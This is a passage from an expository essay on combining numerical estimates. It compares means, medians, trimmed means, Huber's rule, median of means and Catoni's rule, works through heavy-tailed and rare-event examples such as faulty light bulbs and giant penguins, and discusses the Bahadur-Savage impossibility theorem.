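A reader raised a more serious worry in the comments. The reader took Carr's main complaint to be that the researchers had tried the arithmetic mean first, found no wisdom of crowds, and then switched to another average. The reader thought the geometric mean defensible if a theory supports it, but sympathised with statisticians who disapprove of such switching. Anyone who knows the true value can find an average that matches it. One way is to raise every estimate to a power p, take the mean, and then take the p-th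 root. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches zero it becomes the geometric mean. With many log-normal estimates, the result approaches exp(ps²/2) times the median, so some p will match any true value. If the Zurich guesses were log-normal, a power of about 0.08 would have given the exact number of murders and a power of about 0.63 the exact number of rapes, but neither would help estimate the answer to a new question.

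Astral Codex Ten asked its readers for the distance from Paris to Moscow, which is 2,486 km. The typical answer was off by 918 km, and the geometric mean of nearly 7,000 answers was off by 243 km. *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, the post reporting these results, used the geometric mean because some answers were absurd. It concedes that a single question can't show whether its choices were sound or lucky.

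The objection fails if there was a reason to pick the scale before anyone saw the answers. Galton gave one in *The Geometric Mean* (1879). Greys with 4, 8 and 16 parts of white look evenly spaced, so a person trying to match a grey with 8 parts is as likely to pick 16 as 4. If two equally good judges say 4 and 16, the best conclusion is therefore 8, not the arithmetic mean of 10. Galton also argued that a symmetric law of error becomes absurd for wide deviations, since a giant more than twice the average height would imply a dwarf of negative height.

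A reader of Astral Codex Ten gave a similar reason for distances. People work them out by multiplying, for example a speed by a driving time, or by scaling up a distance they know, so mistakes in the steps multiply too. A misplaced decimal point puts the answer off by a factor of ten. Lorenz and colleagues made the same point about their students, many of whom had trouble finding the right order of magnitude, but they did so after seeing the data.

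Past data can also justify a choice of scale. Almaatouq and colleagues note that similar estimation tasks tend to produce similar distributions of answers, so a group that regularly faces the same kind of question could use its own record to choose a rule. If the record includes the true values, it can also reveal bias. The Zurich guesses were fairly symmetric on the logarithmic scale but still centred too low, which could not have been detected on any scale without the true values.

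Positive, right-skewed estimates are not enough to justify using the geometric mean. The gaps between Geiger counter clicks are positive and right-skewed, but their geometric mean converges to 56 seconds, even further from the true 100 than the median. We can tell before seeing the data that the arithmetic mean suits the gaps, because θ is by definition the average gap.

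## Can one rule have the strengths of both?

No rule is more accurate than the mean when the errors are normal, but the median is much safer when a few estimates are far off. Statisticians have devised several rules that fall between the two. To compare them, we can add 97 and 107 to the earlier list of seven estimates. The nine estimates of a true value of 100 are then 94, 96, 97, 98, 99, 101, 103, 107 and 123. The mean is still 102 and the median 99.

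### Four compromises on nine estimates

The trimmed mean drops the same number of estimates from each end of the sorted list and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end removes 94 and 123, and the other seven average 701/7, or 100.1. Dropping none gives the mean, and dropping four from each end leaves only the median. Trimming 10 percent from each end gives a breakdown point of 10 percent, because among 100 estimates an eleventh wild value on the same side would be included in the average.

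In his 1964 paper on contamination, Peter Huber proposed a rule that uses the squared distance for estimates close to the combined value and the absolute distance for those beyond a threshold. Each estimate's pull on the combined value then equals its distance up to the threshold and stays constant beyond it.

The threshold is usually a multiple of σ, which has to be estimated from the data by a method that a wild value can't upset. The nine estimates lie 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 24 away from their median, so the median distance is 3. For a normal distribution the median distance is 0.6745σ, which puts σ at about 4.4. *A Measure Of Relative Efficiency For Location Of A Single Sample* (Sawilowsky, 2002) lists multiples between 1.28 and 1.5 that statisticians have recommended. One of them, 1.345, keeps 95 percent of the mean's efficiency when the errors are normal, and it gives a threshold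 of about 6 here.

With 100 as the combined value, the five estimates below it pull down with forces 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 16. Above it, 101 and 103 pull up with forces 1 and 3, and 107 and 123 each pull up with the maximum force of 6, which also adds up to 16. The forces balance, so Huber's rule gives 100. It matches θ exactly only by luck. Moving 107 and 123 in to 106 and taking the ordinary mean gives the same answer.

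The Hodges–Lehmann estimator averages every pair of estimates and takes the median of those averages. Nine estimates make 36 pairs, and the median of their averages is 100.25.

Unlike a trimmed mean, median of means averages before it deals with outliers. It splits the estimates into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the block averages. Suppose the nine estimates arrived in the order 99, 123, 94, 97, 107, 98, 103, 96, 101. Three blocks of three have averages of 105.3, 100.7 and 100.0, so the answer is 100.7.

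| Rule | Combined value | If 123 becomes 1,230 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 102 | 225 |
| Median of means (three blocks) | 100.7 | 100.7 |
| Hodges–Lehmann | 100.25 | 100.25 |
| Trimmed mean (one from each end) | 100.1 | 100.1 |
| Huber's rule (threshold 6) | 100 | 100 |
| Median | 99 | 99 |

The median of means depends on the order of the estimates. There are 280 ways to split nine estimates into three blocks of three, and the result ranges from 97.7 to 103.7 depending on the split. Orenstein lists this as a practical drawback, along with the lack of guidance on how many blocks to use. He also describes the rule as a computational shortcut for the Hodges–Lehmann estimator.

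### What the compromises cost

For large n, the accuracy of Huber's rule follows from the same kind of argument as the accuracy of the median. Moving the combined value by a small distance d changes the pull of every estimate within the threshold by d and leaves the capped pulls alone. If a share q of the estimates lies within the threshold, the total pull changes by nqd. The total pull at θ has a variance of n times the average squared pull. Dividing by (nq)² gives

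variance of Huber's rule = average squared pull / (nq²)

When the threshold k is very large, almost every pull equals the full error and q is about 1, so the formula gives σ²/n, the variance of the mean. When k is very small, almost every pull has size k and q is about 2k × f(θ), so the formula gives 1/(4n f(θ)²), the variance of the median.

The table applies this to Tukey's mixture, in which some estimates have three times the standard deviation of the rest. The sound estimates have σ = 10, and n = 100. The trimmed mean drops 10 percent from each end, and Huber's threshold is 13.45.

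| Share of estimates with three times the spread | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Huber's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 5% | 1.18 | 1.30 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 10% | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 20% | 1.61 | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.27 |

With no bad estimates, either compromise raises the standard error by only 3 percent. With one bad estimate in ten, both are clearly better than the mean and the median. *Robust Estimation*, a survey that Frank Hampel published in 1973, makes the same comparison against the best rule for each mixture. As the share of bad estimates rises to 10 percent, the mean falls to about 70 percent of the best possible efficiency, while a mean with 6 percent trimmed stays above about 95 percent. According to *A survey of robust statistics* (2006), no single method is most efficient for Huber's problem of errors that are only roughly normal, so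 the answer is a compromise that does well over the whole range.

Orenstein gives comparable figures for the Hodges–Lehmann estimator. It is 95 percent as efficient as the mean for normal errors and 1.5 times as efficient for Laplace errors. For large n, it is at least 0.864 times as efficient as the mean under any symmetric errors, and it can withstand up to 29 percent of the values being bad.

Statisticians disagree about how much to trim. Sawilowsky describes one camp that recommends dropping 20 or 25 percent from each end and another that recommends 5 or 10 percent. The best amount depends on the distribution of the errors. In simulations he cites with samples of ten, the variance was lowest with 16 percent trimming for a contaminated normal distribution, 34 percent for Laplace errors and 40 percent for Cauchy errors. With samples of 20, the best amount for the contaminated normal fell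 to 9 percent.

None of this carries over to skewed errors. For the gaps between the clicks of a Geiger counter, where θ is 100 seconds, the 10 percent trimmed mean converges to 83 seconds as the sample grows. That is closer than the median's 69, but still 17 seconds too low.

### Rare, large misses

Even when the true mean is the right target, as it is for the gaps between clicks, the sample mean can be a risky rule. Its standard error describes the typical miss, but if all we know about the errors is that σ is finite, we can infer little from it about rare, large misses.

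The average squared error of the mean is σ²/n. If the mean misses by more than t with probability P, those misses alone contribute at least Pt² to that average, so

P ≤ σ²/(nt²)

Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper bound on the probability of a large error. That bound becomes only a hundred times smaller when the error is ten times larger, whereas under a normal curve the probability of large errors falls far faster.

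The plain mean can come close to this limit. Suppose σ is 10 and n is 1,000, and each estimate is exactly right except that one time in a million it is 10,000 too high or too low. The variance is 10,000² divided by a million, or 100, as required. About one list in a thousand contains such an error, which moves the mean by 10. Chebyshev's inequality puts the chance of a miss that large at no more than 100/(1,000 × 100), which is also one in a thousand. With normal errors, the mean would miss by more than about 1.04 one time in a thousand.

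Median of means removes most of this risk. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, trace it to several independent papers from the 1980s and 1990s and prove the following guarantee. If the estimates are independent and unbiased with standard deviation σ, then for n estimates in K equal blocks

probability that the median of means misses by more than 2σ√(K/n) ≤ exp(−K/8)

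The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality and the earlier side-counting bound. Each block contains n/K estimates, so its average has a standard error of σ√(K/n). By Chebyshev's inequality, a block average misses θ by more than twice its standard error with probability at most 1/4. The median of the block averages can miss by that much only if at least half of the blocks do. Since the blocks are independent, the side-counting bound with p = 3/4 shows that this happens with probability at most exp(−2K(1/4)²) = exp(−K/8).

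For example, take 5,600 estimates with σ = 10 and split them into 56 blocks of 100. Each block average has a standard error of 1 and at least a 75 percent chance of falling within 2 of θ. On average, at most 14 blocks miss by more than 2, and the median of the block averages can miss by that much only if at least 28 blocks do. The probability of this is at most exp(−7), or about 0.09 percent. With the same failure probability, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the plain mean is within 4.4 of θ.

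With 112 blocks of 50 estimates each, the probability that the median of means is off by more than 2.8 is less than one in a million. At the same probability, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the mean is within 147 of the true value.

At ordinary levels of confidence, however, the plain mean has the better guarantee. With 28 blocks and a 3 percent chance of a miss, the guaranteed margin is 1.4 for median of means and 0.77 for the plain mean, by Chebyshev's inequality. The guarantee for median of means is better only when the acceptable chance of a miss is below about 0.6 percent. Median of means therefore helps a great deal when someone makes ten thousand estimates and needs all of them to be close, but not when they make one estimate and can accept a 5 percent risk.

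### What median of means aims at, and what it gives up

Averages of skewed errors are less skewed than the errors themselves, so the median of the block averages lies close to the mean. For the Geiger counter gaps, median of means converges to about 97 seconds with blocks of 10 and to 99.7 with blocks of 100.

The remaining bias is about θK/(3n), and the rule's standard error is about 1.25θ/√n. If K is √n, the bias is about a quarter of the standard error, so it does little harm. Lugosi and Mendelson prove a general version of this result for errors whose average cubed size is finite. The number of blocks can then grow in proportion to √n, and one choice of K gives good guarantees over a wide range of probabilities. They also show that without that assumption, no rule can be close to the best at every level of confidence, so the user has to decide beforehand how rare a miss must be. A finite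 variance also doesn't ensure that every block contains the rare values on which θ may depend.

The main drawback of the median of means is noise. With many large blocks, the block averages are nearly normal, whatever the shape of the errors, as long as their variance is finite. The median of many normal values has about π/2 times the variance of their mean, so the variance of the median of means is about πσ²/(2n). Its efficiency relative to the mean is therefore 0.637, the same as the median's under normal errors. The median becomes more efficient when the errors are sharply peaked, but the median of means doesn't, because averaging within the blocks removes the peak. The loss is extreme with Cauchy errors, because a block average is no more precise than a single estimate. The median of means of 10,000 estimates in 100 blocks is then only as precise as the median of 100 estimates.

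Median of means also protects poorly against frequent blunders. One wild value spoils its block, so with 56 blocks of 100, 28 wild values among the 5,600 estimates can ruin the result if each falls in a different block. If each estimate has a 10 percent chance of being a blunder and the blocks hold ten estimates, about 65 percent of the blocks contain at least one on average. Liu and Roberts (2026), in *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied this problem in programs that search for the lowest point of a function when each evaluation, such as a simulation run, can return a noisy or failed result. When more than half of the runs return the exact value, the median recovers it with high probability, however bad the failures are, but median of means lacks this guarantee. Liu and Roberts recommend the median when it agrees with the quantity of interest,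 and median of means when the problem concerns a mean and the variance is finite.

In their experiments, the rules differed little under normal errors or Student t errors with 3 degrees of freedom, but clearly under Student t errors with 1 degree of freedom (the Cauchy case) and with outright failures.

### Catoni's rule and the best possible constant

Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, found a rule that is nearly as safe under any errors of finite variance as the mean is under normal errors. It resembles Huber's rule in that each estimate pulls the combined value towards itself. An estimate at distance x pulls with a force of

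a × ln(1 + x/a + x²/(2a²))

where a is a scale that depends on σ, n and the required confidence. For estimates much closer than a, the force is almost equal to the distance, as in the mean. For distant ones it grows only logarithmically.

In the example with 5,600 estimates and a 0.09 percent chance of a miss, Catoni's scale a is about 190. An estimate 50 away from the combined value counts as if it were 49.5 away. One that is 10,000 away counts as if it were about 1,390 away, so it shifts the combined value by roughly 0.25, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary average. Huber's threshold is a fixed multiple of σ, so when the errors are skewed, it leaves a bias that more estimates don't remove. Catoni's scale grows with n, so the combined value still converges to the true mean.

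If the chance of a miss on each side must be at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the error of Catoni's rule is no more than

σ√(2 ln(1/δ) / (n − 2 ln(1/δ)))

The table compares the guaranteed margins for σ = 10 and n = 5,600. The second column gives the exact margin for the mean if the errors are known to be normal, and the other three columns give margins that hold for any errors with that σ.

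| Chance of a larger miss | Mean, normal errors | Mean, any errors | Median of means | Catoni's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.29 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 0.39 |
| 0.09% | 0.44 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 0.52 |
| less than one in a million | 0.66 | 147 | 2.8 | 0.73 |

For large n, Catoni's margin is √2 × σ√(ln(1/δ)/n). The constant in the median-of-means guarantee is √32, or about 5.7, though part of the difference comes from a loose proof. No rule can guarantee a constant below √2 for small δ, even when the errors are normal. In experiments with 100 to 2,000 estimates drawn from mixtures of two or three normal distributions, Catoni found that his rules could narrow confidence intervals by more than 25 percent.

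A practical disadvantage of Catoni's rule is that setting its scale requires σ or an upper bound on it, while median of means requires neither. Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, report that Lee and Valiant constructed a rule in 2022 that reaches √2 without requiring σ, but only in the limit of large n.

Van Parys and Zwart themselves worked out how fast the chance of a miss can fall. Suppose we fix a margin Δ and know only that the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of at most σ. They built a rule for which

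probability of overshooting by more than Δ ≤ (1 + Δ²/σ²)^(−n/2)

and the same limit applies to undershooting. They also proved that no rule of any kind can make its worst-case probability shrink at a faster exponential rate as n grows. With σ = 10, n = 100 and Δ = 5, the limit is 1.25^(−50), or about 1.4 in 100,000 on each side. Chebyshev's inequality gives 4 percent for the plain mean, both sides together. When Δ is small compared with σ, the formula is close to exp(−nΔ²/(2σ²)), the rate for normal errors, and this again leads to the constant √2.

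Catoni chose a logarithmic shape for his pulls because it made the proof work. Van Parys and Zwart derived the same kind of shape by searching over all rules in which the pull never decreases with distance. They also studied errors so heavy-tailed that σ is infinite. Earlier researchers had found a rule for this case but couldn't tell whether its constant was the best possible, and Van Parys and Zwart proved that it was.

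### Learning the shape from the estimates

Catoni's rule guards against the worst errors that a given σ permits. When the errors are symmetric, using the shape of their distribution may give a much better estimate. Laplace gave up on this in 1818 because observers don't know the distribution of their errors, but a long list of estimates contains a good deal of information about it.

Suppose we sort the nine estimates and pair the lowest with the highest, the second-lowest with the second-highest, and so on. The midpoints of the pairs are 108.5, 101.5, 100 and 99.5, and the median, 99, is left over. Many rules are weighted averages of these five numbers. The mean gives each midpoint a weight of 2/9 and the median a weight of 1/9. A trimmed mean gives no weight to the outer pairs. The midrange gives all the weight to the outermost pair. This is a poor choice for this list but an excellent one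 for uniform errors, because the lowest and highest estimates then lie very close to the fixed ends of the range. With σ = 10 and n = 100, the standard error of the midrange is 0.24 for uniform errors, against 1.00 for the mean and 1.73 for the median. For normal errors, the standard error of the midrange is about 3.0.

Wang and Gao (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Adaptive Location Estimation via Multiscale Mid-Summaries*, set the weights from the data. They use only pairs whose ranks double each time, such as the 5th from each end, then the 10th, the 20th and the 40th, because midpoints at neighbouring ranks are nearly identical. A midpoint is more accurate when the estimates near its pair are tightly packed, so a small distance from the 5th estimate to the 10th gives the midpoint of the 5th pair a high weight. They measure these distances on a part of the data set aside for this, and weight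 each midpoint by its rank divided by the squared distance.

They prove that this rule is as accurate as the best rule for the true shape, up to a constant factor, whenever the errors are symmetric and log-concave. Log-concave means that the logarithm of the error curve never bends upwards, as is the case for normal, Laplace, logistic, uniform and triangular errors. The Cauchy and Student t distributions are excluded because their tails are too heavy. The result holds for finite n, whereas theorems going back to the 1950s show that the shape can be learned with no loss of accuracy in the limit of large n. However, the constant factor may matter in practice. A rule that is twice as inaccurate as the ideal one also satisfies such a theorem, and under normal errors the median is only 1.25 times as inaccurate as the mean.

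Compton and Valiant had come close to this result in *Attainability of Two-Point Testing Rates for Finite-Sample Location Estimation* (2025). Their method tries many candidate centres and keeps one around which the estimates are almost balanced between left and right at every distance. For log-concave errors, its margin is within logarithmic factors of the ideal one. They also proved that no method can come this close for every symmetric curve with a single peak. Such a curve may have narrow features that would let someone who knew about them locate θ very precisely, but a method that doesn't use that knowledge can't distinguish them from chance clusters of estimates.

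### Twenty sets of old measurements

Nearly all the comparisons so far use invented errors. Stigler (1977), in *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, tested eleven rules on historical measurements of physical constants whose values are now known precisely. His twenty data sets came from 1761 observations of the sun's parallax (which gives its distance from the earth), Henry Cavendish's 1798 measurements of the earth's density, and measurements of the speed of light from around 1880. He scored each rule by the size of its error relative to the other rules' errors. Light trimming did somewhat better than the plain mean, and the mean did well against many of the newer rules.

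Trimming improves the mean of Cavendish's 29 values for the Earth's density, which Guilford Press reprints from Stigler's paper. Most of the values lie between 5.1 and 5.9 times the density of water, but one is 4.88 and another is 4.07. The modern value is about 5.51. The mean is 5.42, and dropping two values from each end raises it to 5.46, which is also the median. This light trimming removes almost half of the mean's error, and going all the way to the median removes no more.

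Albert Michelson's measurements of the speed of light show why we can learn little about the rules from such a test. According to DASL's *Michelson*, a page in a library of teaching data, he made 100 determinations in 1879. Their mean is 299,852 km/s and their median 299,850. Stigler considered 299,734.5 the right value for comparison, after allowing for Michelson's corrections. Both estimates are therefore nearly 120 km/s too high, and the 2 km/s between them hardly matters. When a shared error is this large, the rule that scores best may do so only because noise happened to move its estimate towards the true value.

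The twenty data sets also provide less evidence than twenty independent experiments would. *Michelson, the Master of Light, and his data* explains that Stigler split the 100 determinations into five sets of 20 for convenience. Michelson worked on irregular days, made up to ten determinations on some of them and varied several conditions, so treating the sets as independent experiments is only a first approximation.

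One question raised in the comments published with Stigler's paper was whether old physics measurements resemble modern data, for example in the social sciences. Stigler replied that he would welcome evidence. Simson (1993), in *Does Robust Estimation Change Conclusions From Economic Data?*, describes a 1982 follow-up in which Rocke, Downs and Rocke tried twelve rules on 47 data sets from analytical chemistry. Unlike Stigler, they favoured robust rules, which resist wild values. They argued that each field has to run this test on its own typical data. Simson's own study compared robust methods with least squares, the counterpart of the mean for fitting equations, on 90 economic data sets. The forecasts were similar, but the results of hypothesis tests often differed.

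To compare the rules for use in education and psychology, Sawilowsky drew samples of 10 to 100 from seven large sets of test scores and measured the widths of the resulting confidence intervals. Light trimming generally gave narrower intervals than heavy trimming, and Huber's rule usually gave narrower ones still. For the smooth, symmetric scores and samples of 20, the interval from Huber's rule was 92 percent as wide as the one from 5 percent trimming and 83 percent as wide as the one from 25 percent trimming. For one very skewed set, it was 38 percent as wide as the interval from 5 percent trimming. The 38 percent figure is weaker evidence for Huber's rule, because the two rules estimate different values when scores are skewed, and a narrow interval can be centred on the wrong one.

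## What if most estimates are zero and a few are very large?

All the compromise rules limit the pull of distant estimates. This does harm when the distant estimates hold most of the information about θ, as happens when people count a rare event in small samples. Suppose 1 percent of a factory's light bulbs are faulty, so θ, measured in percent, is 1. Each of n inspectors tests one bulb and reports the percentage of faulty bulbs in that sample, which is 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Each estimate has expected value 0.01 × 100 = 1, so it is unbiased, although no inspector reports a number near 1.

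The median is 0 unless at least half of the estimates are 100. Among three inspectors, the chance that two or more find a faulty bulb is about 3 in 10,000. Among 11, the chance that six or more do is below one in a billion. With ordinary skew, as in the Geiger counter gaps, someone who knows the shape of the errors can correct the median. That is impossible here, because the median of a large group would be 0 whether 1 percent or 30 percent of the bulbs were faulty.

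### How many estimates the mean needs

The mean of 50 estimates is 0 with probability 60.5 percent, 2 with probability 30.6 percent, and 4 or more otherwise. It can't be 1, because a single faulty bulb among 50 gives 2. With 50 estimates, the median is almost never further from θ than the mean is, and its average squared error is smaller (1 against 1.98). Scoring the two rules on closeness would therefore favor the median, even though it gives the same answer for nearly every factory.

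The squares of the estimates average 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. Subtracting θ² gives a variance of 99, so σ is 9.95 and the standard error of the mean is 9.95/√n. Since θ is 1, this is also the relative error, and it is close to 1/√(0.01n). The accuracy therefore depends on the number of faulty bulbs the inspectors can expect to find, which is 0.01n. A relative error of 10 percent requires about 100 faulty bulbs, or about 10,000 estimates.

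| Number of estimates | Faulty bulbs expected | Chance that every estimate is 0 | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 60.5% | 1.41 |
| 100 | 1 | 36.6% | 0.99 |
| 300 | 3 | 4.9% | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 100 | practically none | 0.10 |

The compromises do no better than the median. A 10 percent trimmed mean is 0 unless more than 10 percent of the estimates are 100, and in a large group the Hodges–Lehmann estimator is 0 unless more than about 29 percent are. Huber's rule usually sets its threshold using the estimates' median distance from their median, which is 0 here, so it reduces to the median.

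Median of means takes the median of block averages, so its answer depends on the block size. A block of 68 estimates contains only zeros with probability 0.99⁶⁸, or 50.5 percent, and a block of 69 with probability 49.98 percent. With a very large number of blocks, the answer is therefore 0 for every block size up to 68, and 100/69, or 1.45, at 69. It then falls to 0.60 at 167 and jumps to 1.19 at 168. Blocks of 100 give exactly 1, but only someone who already knew θ would know to choose them. The guarantee from the previous section still holds, since an answer of 0 is off by only 1 and the margin for blocks of 68 is 2.4, but a margin more than twice as large as θ is not much use.

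### The penguins nobody weighed

The inspectors know that no estimate can exceed 100, but in Gott and colleagues' penguin parable, nobody knows the largest possible value. One penguin in a million is a giant, and these giants raise the true mean weight from 100 to 200 lb. A sample of a million penguins contains no giants about 37 percent of the time, which gives a mean of about 100 lb. It contains exactly one about 37 percent of the time, which gives a mean of about 200 lb. Otherwise it contains two or more, and its mean is about 300 lb or higher.

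The formula σ/√n is still correct for this population. With the giants included, σ is about 100,000 lb, so the mean of a million weights has a standard error of about 100 lb. A sample without giants has a spread of only 10 lb, so the standard error estimated from it is 0.01 lb.

When all 50 bulb estimates are 0, their spread is also 0, so the usual formula gives an estimate of 0 with a standard error of 0. *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) shows that the bootstrap fails in the same way. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the original sample, and if the original sample is all zeros, so are the new ones. For 50 bulbs, the usual nominal 95 percent interval contains θ only about 40 percent of the time.

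Testing the weights for normality wouldn't help, because a sample that happens to contain no very heavy penguins is an ordinary sample from a normal curve. Gott and colleagues suppose that the heaviest of the million penguins weighs 147.5 lb. Under a normal curve, the chance that the next penguin weighs more than 200 lb is about 10⁻²³. But if there is a second, heavier species a million times rarer than the first, that chance is one in a million. Without assuming a curve, we can say only that each of the 1,000,001 penguins, including the next one, is equally likely to be the heaviest, an argument they take from Hill. The next penguin therefore has a 1/1,000,001 chance of weighing more than 147.5 lb, and the data don't show how much more it might weigh.

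### The theorem of Bahadur and Savage

We can make the giants as rare as we like without changing the true mean by making them heavier. Suppose only one penguin in 100 billion is a giant, but each giant weighs 10 trillion lb. The true mean is still 200 lb, and a sample of a million penguins contains a giant only once in 100,000 tries.

Suppose a method calculates intervals that contain the true mean at least 95 percent of the time, whatever the population. For the population with these giants, the interval must contain 200 at least 95 percent of the time. Samples from a population without giants look the same except once in 100,000 tries, so the interval must contain 200 at least 94.999 percent of the time there too, although the true mean is 100. Making the giants rarer brings that figure as close to 95 percent as we like, and changing their size as well lets us replace 200 with a thousand,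 a million or any other number. The interval must therefore contain any given number at least 95 percent of the time, which makes it useless.

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved this in general. Their theorem covers any class of distributions that meets three conditions:

- every distribution in the class has a finite mean;
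- every number is the mean of some distribution in the class;
- mixing two distributions from the class gives another one in the class.

If an interval contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − α for every distribution in such a class, it also contains any other given number with probability at least 1 − α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves this for the class of all distributions with a finite mean by mixing in a rare huge value, as above. It adds that the expected length of the interval is infinite.

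A test of a proposed mean that wrongly rejects a true value at most 5 percent of the time also rejects a false one at most 5 percent of the time, so it is no better than rejecting at random 5 percent of the time. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) explains that letting the observer decide during sampling when to stop doesn't help, and that no one can calculate from the data a reliable upper limit on the average error of any method of estimating the mean.

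The mean still converges to θ despite the theorem, because for each population some n is large enough. But the lecture notes *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* point out that this n depends on the population, and we can't tell from the sample which population it came from. Assuming that σ is finite doesn't help, because the distributions with finite variance meet all three conditions. The 2022 paper *Catoni-style confidence sequences* explains that the user must know an actual upper limit on σ or on some similar quantity. Median of means gives an estimate without σ, but its guaranteed margin is a multiple of σ, so someone who doesn't know σ can't calculate the margin.

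The theorem doesn't apply to the median, because changing one penguin in 100 billion hardly moves it. Medarametla and Candès (2021) prove in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* that no useful interval for the mean exists without assumptions, and that the interval found by counting sides contains the median whatever the distribution. For the light bulbs, that interval almost always runs from 0 to 0, which correctly locates the median but gives the inspectors no information about θ.

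If the estimates can't be negative, we can also set a lower limit on θ. Their mean can exceed 20θ at most 5 percent of the time, since otherwise it would average more than θ. So we can be 95 percent confident that θ is at least a twentieth of the mean. Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, found a much less cautious rule for setting a lower limit, which keeps the chance of overestimating θ below a chosen level in large samples. Setting an upper limit requires information beyond the estimates themselves.

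### Reporting a limit instead of zero

Fifty inspectors who all report 0 shouldn't conclude that θ is 0. If the event has probability q, the chance of n zeros in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−nq) for small q. This falls to 5 percent when nq is about 3, so after n zeros

q < 3/n, with 95 percent confidence

For 50 bulbs the limit is 6 percent (5.8 percent by the exact formula), so the inspectors can report that θ is below 6. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages and can conclude that fewer than 15 percent of the pages have a typo. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, but only for n above 30. For n = 10 the rule gives 30 percent, while the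 exact limit is 26 percent.

The limit is deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding several limits together makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose 1,000 patients have had none of 20 possible complications. The limit for each complication is 0.3 percent, and the 20 limits add up to 6 percent. But the limit for having any of the 20 is also just 0.3 percent, because none of the 1,000 patients had one.

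*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using everything known beforehand instead. If that knowledge is equivalent to seeing *a* events in *b* earlier cases, the estimate after *n* zeros is *a*/(*n* + *b*). An inspector whose experience of similar factories is equivalent to 2 faulty bulbs in 400 would estimate 2/450, or 0.44 percent, after 50 good bulbs. Priors meant to be neutral are less helpful because they give different estimates. The uniform prior is equivalent to one event in two cases and gives 1.9 percent, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, is equivalent to half an event in one case and gives 1.0 percent.

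### Separating how often from how much

In the bulb example, every non-zero estimate is 100. Usually the large values also vary in size, which makes the mean noisier. Suppose an insurer wants to know the average yearly cost of fires per house. One house in 100 has a fire, and claims have a standard deviation three times their average. The squared relative error of the mean cost over n houses is then about (1 + 3²)/(0.01n), so 10 percent accuracy takes about 100,000 houses, compared with 10,000 if all claims were the same size.

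The insurer can estimate the frequency of fires and the average claim separately and multiply them. If both estimates come from the same houses, the product equals the mean, so nothing improves. The estimate improves when the insurer has better information about one of the two. For example, 10,000 past claims from other insurers give the average claim with a relative error of 3 percent. The insurer then needs its own records only for the frequency, and 10,000 houses give a total error of about 10.4 percent. This assumes that the other insurers' claims are similar to its own.

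### Knowing how large a value can be

The 3/n rule limits how common unseen penguins are, but not how much they weigh. If none of a million weighed penguins is heavier than 147.5 lb, then with 95 percent confidence, fewer than 3 in a million penguins are. If biologists know that no penguin can weigh more than 200 lb, these heavier penguins add at most 0.0006 lb to the mean. If the only known limit is 100 million lb, they could add up to 300 lb.

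When all values lie between known limits a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that is valid for every distribution and every n:

mean ± (b − a) × √(ln(2/α)/(2n))

For 10,000 bulbs, with limits of 0 and 100 and α = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 1.36, and the usual normal formula gives about 0.2. Hoeffding's is wider because it allows for the largest σ possible within the limits, 50, while the bulbs have a σ of 9.95. Romano and Wolf constructed an interval that is also valid for every distribution within the limits, and its width approaches that of the normal interval as n grows.

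Outside knowledge other than a maximum can also help. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists two kinds that existing methods use, a known variance and a condition on the tails. The blogger ekernf01, in *You can't estimate the mean*, suggests ruling out rare values instead of large ones. If every kind of penguin makes up at least one in 10,000 of the population, a sample of a million misses any given kind with probability at most e⁻¹⁰⁰. But he warns that rare things can be quite common in practice. He finds it easier to rule out absurdly large values, because for almost any quantity people measure, some results would be too large to believe.

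## What if only a few of the estimates carry any information?

In the light-bulb example, every inspector's report was equally unreliable. Often, though, some estimates are much better than others, and nobody knows which. *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of users rating a product that some of them know well and others hardly at all.

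Suppose n independent estimates are all centred on θ, but each has its own standard deviation σᵢ. An unknown m of them are informative, with σᵢ no larger than 1, and the rest may be almost pure noise. *Learning Entangled Single-Sample Gaussians in the Subset-of-Signals Model* (Liang and Yuan, 2020) introduced this version of the problem. The noisy estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, unlike blunders that all fall on one side, so θ can be located even when nearly all the estimates are useless.

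### What someone who knew the σᵢ would do

If the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the weighted average of the estimates has variance Σwᵢ²σᵢ². Moving a little weight from estimate i to estimate j changes the variance in proportion to wⱼσⱼ² − wᵢσᵢ². At the minimum no such move helps, so wᵢσᵢ² must be the same for every estimate. Each weight is therefore proportional to 1/σᵢ², and

variance of the weighted mean = 1/Σ(1/σᵢ²)

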